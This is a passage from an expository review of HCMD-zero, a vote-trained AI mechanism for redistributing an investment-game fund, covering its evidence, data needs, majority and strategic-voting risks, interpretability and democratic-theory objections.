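In the abstract for their workshop poster, Balaguer and colleagues wrote that HCMD-zero's mechanisms were "consistently preferred by human participants over baseline alternatives", and they also used "consistently preferred" in the first version of the preprint. One vote against one baseline, with a p-value just above the usual threshold, does not support "consistently" or the plural "alternatives". The revised abstract, which describes a mechanism that people preferred over "a strong baseline", is closer to the evidence but still treats the preference as established. In their 2025 review article, Tacchetti and colleagues used the plural again, describing the mechanism as more popular than "strong baseline social planning policies conceived by humans".

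The liberal egalitarian rule was a sensible choice for a single test because it was the strongest of the older rules. A mechanism that ties with it would probably beat an equal split, but voting cycles are possible, so nobody can be sure without a vote. The preprint also reports no vote between HCMD-zero's mechanism and HCRM.

Balaguer and colleagues also report only one training run. A different random starting mechanism, or different people in the first few groups, might have led to a better or worse rule. Repeating the whole process would cost about another $40,000. A cheaper check would be to retrain the mechanism on the final virtual participants from several random starts. This would show whether the last step reliably leads to the same rule, but it would not test the earlier rounds of data collection.

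### The amount of human data

HCMD-zero also appears to need less data than Democratic AI. Balaguer and colleagues estimate that it needs about three-quarters less, because they used 1,242 games (three for each of the 414 groups) and the earlier project used 4,809.

According to Koster and colleagues' preprint, only 2,491 of the 4,809 games had all four players. In the others, a program that made random choices had replaced at least one person who dropped out. HCMD-zero used about half as many games as the 2,491 complete ones. The incomplete games were still of some use, because the researchers discarded the program's choices but kept those of the people who stayed. If all of HCMD-zero's games were complete, a fair estimate of the ratio is between a quarter and a half.

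The older dataset was also poorly suited to its later use. It came from a series of pilot experiments, and only 1,614 of the games used endowments that appeared in the later tests of HCRM. Another 1,895 had tail players with three different endowments, such as 5, 4 and 3 coins, and the remaining 1,300 had random endowments. None of the games had tail players with 6 or 8 coins each. This variety may have helped the virtual participants generalise, but a team trying to use as little data as possible would probably have collected different data. Some of HCMD-zero's reduction in data may therefore come from better planning rather than from self-play or repeated data collection.

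HCMD-zero had a smaller dataset than Democratic AI, but it learned from that data how people vote as well as how they contribute. Democratic AI relied on a hand-written voting formula. To find out which method makes better use of data, a team could train both on the same number of games and have new players vote between the resulting mechanisms.

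## Limits of the method and the objection that voting is not democracy

A mechanism can win a vote and still treat some people badly. Balaguer and colleagues accept that a policy shaped by its users is "only as good as the democratic process allows", since a majority can override a minority and people can vote strategically. They also note that neural networks are hard to understand for the people they affect, and that people have to live under unfinished rules while the researchers gather data.

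### Majorities and minorities

HCMD-zero's training score counts every vote equally, however much the outcome matters to the voter. Suppose changing the mechanism would make each of the three tail players 5 percentage points more likely to vote for it and the head player 14 points less likely. The mechanism would gain 0.15 of a vote and lose 0.14 on average, so the change would raise the score even if the head player lost far more money than the other three gained in total.

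The head player is in the minority but has some power, because the tail players also lose when the head player stops contributing. If three players had 10 coins each and the fourth had 2, the others would lose little when the fourth stopped contributing. HCMD-zero's experiments included no groups like this.

Koster and colleagues argue that the "tyranny of the majority" is less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. They concede that the method could favour a majority in other settings, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the training score, much as laws do. But someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, so the designer would again be choosing part of the goal.

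### Strategic behaviour

In the final test, players voted between only two mechanisms, so a player who cared only about the next game could not gain by voting against their own preference. During training, both games ran under the same mechanism, so the vote could not change which mechanism came next. Balaguer and colleagues describe players as knowing that the mechanism changes between games, but it changed only in the final test. The financial incentive to vote truthfully during training therefore relied on players not knowing how the training worked.

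People who did know might try to steer it, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out. Head players could agree, for instance, to contribute nothing whenever they received less than 40% of the fund. The virtual participants would copy this behaviour, and training would probably produce a rule that paid head players more, since everyone's payouts depend on head players' coins. Taxpayers who expected to live under the finished rule would have a much stronger reason to do this than volunteers who play once and leave.

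Tacchetti and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this problem has no direct parallel in computer vision or language models, because people can also plant misleading images or text in the training data of those systems. But HCMD-zero would learn from the people its rule will govern, so almost all of them would have a motive to mislead it.

Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that someone could train an artificial participant to disrupt a finished mechanism, much as small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. Balaguer and colleagues did not test their mechanism against such a participant. Tacchetti and colleagues also mention a study that trained a network to undermine people's choices in a simple decision task, using similar cycles of collecting data, imitating people and retraining.

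### Rules that people can understand

Leaving out memory makes the policy possible to chart. Koster and colleagues point out that it also protects privacy, because the mechanism cannot track what a particular player did in earlier rounds.

A chart helps researchers, but the players never saw one. In the Democratic AI study, players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than an equal split, even though an equal split is about as simple as a rule can be. Their ratings may have depended more on how well they did than on how well they understood the rule.

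There is better evidence in Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, the later study in which a mechanism hands out resources and players decide how much to give back. The researchers examined their neural mechanism's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule mixes an equal split with a split in proportion to what each player last gave back. The weight on the equal split is

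(*R*/200)²²,

where *R* is the amount in the pool and 200 is the most it can hold. With 180 units in the pool, the equal split gets a weight of only 10%. With 194, it gets 51%. The rule therefore rewards contributors until the pool is almost full and then shares more evenly.

Players earned slightly less under this rule than under the retrained neural mechanism, but they rated it as fairer and easier to understand and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers explained the simple rule in writing but told players only the goal of the neural mechanism. They had also trained the neural mechanism to raise earnings rather than to be popular.

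A designer using HCMD-zero could add the same step by turning the trained network into a readable rule and holding a vote on it.

### Living under an unfinished rule

Balaguer and colleagues say that the method's need for experimentation is perhaps its most important limit. In the first iteration, 73 groups, or 292 people, played under a random rule. This did them little harm, since they received a guaranteed minimum payment and participants' pay averaged $18 an hour. A random tax rule could do a great deal of harm, and HCMD-zero would need to try several more unfinished rules after it.

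As one remedy, Balaguer and colleagues suggest restricting the policies the network can choose. A designer could, for example, guarantee every player 10% of the fund and let the network divide the remaining 60%. This would protect players from the worst early rules, but it would also have ruled out the finished mechanism, which in one case gave 6.1% of the fund to a head player who contributed nothing. To set such a limit, the designer has to judge in advance what counts as harmful, and may exclude a rule that people would have voted for.

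The other remedy is a "warm start", in which the mechanism first trains on simulated data so that the first real participants face something better than a random rule. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from the policy that would be best for rational players. This assumes rationality again, but only for the first step, and later data from real people could correct the resulting mistakes.

The method might have large mistakes to correct, since real head players soon stopped contributing under the mechanism that Koster and colleagues trained on rational players. Nobody has tested whether HCMD-zero would recover from such a start and arrive at the same rule.

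The method could also be tried first in settings where bad rules would do little damage. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues suggest using their own, similar approach for recommendation algorithms, rewards for contributing to online communities, and queues in amusement parks.

### Simulated learners in *The Good Shepherd*

*The Good Shepherd*, the companion preprint from February 2022, offers one way to produce simulated data for a warm start. Balaguer and colleagues presented it at the same workshop as HCMD-zero. Both papers address the problem that people change their behaviour when the rule changes.

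Tacchetti and colleagues explain that training becomes unstable if a mechanism and its participants adapt at similar speeds, because the mechanism is always fitted to how people used to behave. They compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction. HCMD-zero holds its virtual participants fixed while the mechanism trains, then collects data from new people to find out how behaviour has changed. *The Good Shepherd* uses two nested loops, in which simulated players learn from scratch under each version of the mechanism.

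In the inner loop, four players face a fixed mechanism. Each is represented by a single number, *ρ*, the fraction of their endowment they contribute, which starts at random. After every round, the program adjusts the number to increase that player's own earnings, *R*:

new *ρ*ᵢ = old *ρ*ᵢ + 0.1 × (rate at which *R*ᵢ changes with *ρ*ᵢ)

Under an equal split, a player loses 0.6 of every coin contributed. For a player with an endowment of 0.5 (endowments in this study range from 0.2 to 1), the rate is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, and *ρ* falls by 0.03 a round. Under the libertarian rule, the same player gains 0.6 on every coin contributed, and *ρ* rises by 0.03 a round. After ten rounds, the share of the endowment the player contributes would have fallen by 30 percentage points under the equal split or risen by 30 under the libertarian rule, unless it reached 0% or 100% first.

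The outer loop then changes the mechanism to increase the players' average earnings over all ten rounds. Because this average covers the whole learning process, a mechanism scores higher if it leads players to learn to contribute. Balaguer and colleagues repeated the outer loop 5,000 times, with new random players each time.

These players can respond to a rule that no real person has encountered, because their behaviour follows from the incentives. They could also shift abruptly from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, because each player's best choice can depend on what the others are doing. Imitation tends to miss these shifts. But unlike HCMD-zero, this method assumes that players want only to maximise their own earnings, and it relies on the designer to choose the mechanism's goal.

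The choice of goal matters because maximizing players' total earnings rewards a mechanism for reducing inequality only where doing so raises contributions. The whole fund goes back to the players, so their total earnings equal their endowments plus 0.6 times their contributions, whoever receives the money. In a test with real people who had endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, groups earned more on average under the trained mechanism than under a random split or any of the three older rules. Balaguer and colleagues reported no significance test for this result and did not ask players to vote.

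Models that copy people's behaviour and models that assume their motives can both predict poorly in unfamiliar situations. Tacchetti and colleagues note that motives can be hard to infer from behaviour, particularly when nobody has observed people outside an equilibrium.

### The objection from democratic theory

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to the name "Democratic AI". They regard the research as potentially important, but describe it as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They argue that democracy involves much more than finding the policy that most people prefer.

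Sætra and colleagues draw on several political theorists. Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition in which voters choose leaders and then let them govern, with the competition giving leaders a reason to govern well. Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which different groups make themselves heard. Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative theorists hold that the strength of the arguments should decide political questions, and that people may change their minds through discussion. Sætra and colleagues doubt that an algorithm that adds up people's preferences can allow for this kind of deliberation. They also cite Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that conflict is part of politics and that some disagreements should remain unresolved.

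One of their practical worries is that the label could mislead the public about what democracy is. Another is that if governments applied AI to political questions without enough debate, power could pass to the corporations that have the data, computing power and expertise.

The comment does not mention HCMD-zero, and the complaint about the name applies less to it because the preprint's title describes the mechanisms as "value aligned". However, the preprint does present the method as an application of "one person, one vote".

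The objections about leadership and organisations apply fully to HCMD-zero too, because players in the investment game can contribute coins and vote but cannot propose a rule, form a party or choose a representative. Its training is also less like an election than the earlier method's name suggests, because none of the 1,656 people whose votes shaped the mechanism could choose between two rules.

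HCMD-zero does slightly better on deliberation than a method that measures preferences once. It collects new votes in every iteration, so a change in what people want can influence the mechanism. But these changes come from playing under a different mechanism, without anyone hearing an argument or having to give a reason.

The concern about corporate power is weaker at the scale of this experiment. Each round of training took a few hours on a single graphics processor, and the whole study cost about $40,000, which many universities could afford. Running the method on a national tax system would require powers that only a government has.

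Koster and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism in the Democratic AI article. They wrote that their results do not support "AI government" and that the method is "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". Researchers would use it to develop policies, and elected representatives would decide whether to implement them. Sætra and colleagues do not discuss this passage. This arrangement would still allow for leadership, organisations and public debate after the algorithm has produced a proposal, though it does not justify the name "Democratic AI".

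Developing a policy is harder to separate from implementing it with HCMD-zero, because the method develops a rule by applying unfinished versions of it to people. This does not matter much in an online game. In a real economy, each round of data collection would itself be a policy decision, and elected representatives would have to approve it before anyone knew what the final rule would be.

By 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues had cited the comment and agreed that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, and developing language models that help people reach agreement through discussion.

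Several of them, including Balaguer, have worked on the last of these. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied groups of three to five people in the UK who wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted a statement of consensus, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers then trained other language models to write on behalf of particular participants. They defined a good stand-in as one that leads the group to an outcome just as good for its members, even if it doesn't reproduce the person's exact words.

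This imitates people more individually than HCMD-zero's vote model, which uses the same weights for everyone. Designers could use it to test a discussion process before trying it with real people, and Jarrett and colleagues conclude that training such stand-ins is feasible. A deliberative theorist would not accept it as a replacement for the discussion, because the absent person never hears the arguments and so cannot be persuaded by them.

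### Later use of the method

No one appears to have published an independent replication of HCMD-zero as of December 2026. The nearest thing to a test of its training loop is the common-pool study, which comes from the same group and cites Democratic AI and *The Good Shepherd* but not HCMD-zero. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues recorded 303 games under random and hand-written rules, trained a prototype, and then recorded another 234 games under it. They trained their first full mechanism on virtual players built from these 537 games, and their second on virtual players built from 990 games.

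The results support the idea of repeatedly recording and imitating people. They do not test what distinguishes HCMD-zero, because the mechanisms were trained to maximise total earnings, without self-play or votes, and the process began with rules that the researchers had written.

Repeated games could be a useful check on HCMD-zero. Its final vote followed a single ten-round game under each rule, so players' preferences might have changed with more experience. In one of the study's experiments, groups played three games in a row under the same mechanism. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second neural mechanism and fell under a rule that rewarded players in proportion to what they gave back.

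Researchers outside the group have used the broader approach without human data. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a neural mechanism to divide resources among simulated players connected in a network. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, compared with about 50% when players received shares in proportion to their contributions and almost none under an equal split. They then reduced the mechanism's policy to simpler rules, one of which performed almost as well. The simulated players followed a standard formula from evolutionary game theory and did not vote, so the study provides no evidence about whether HCMD-zero's loop works with people.
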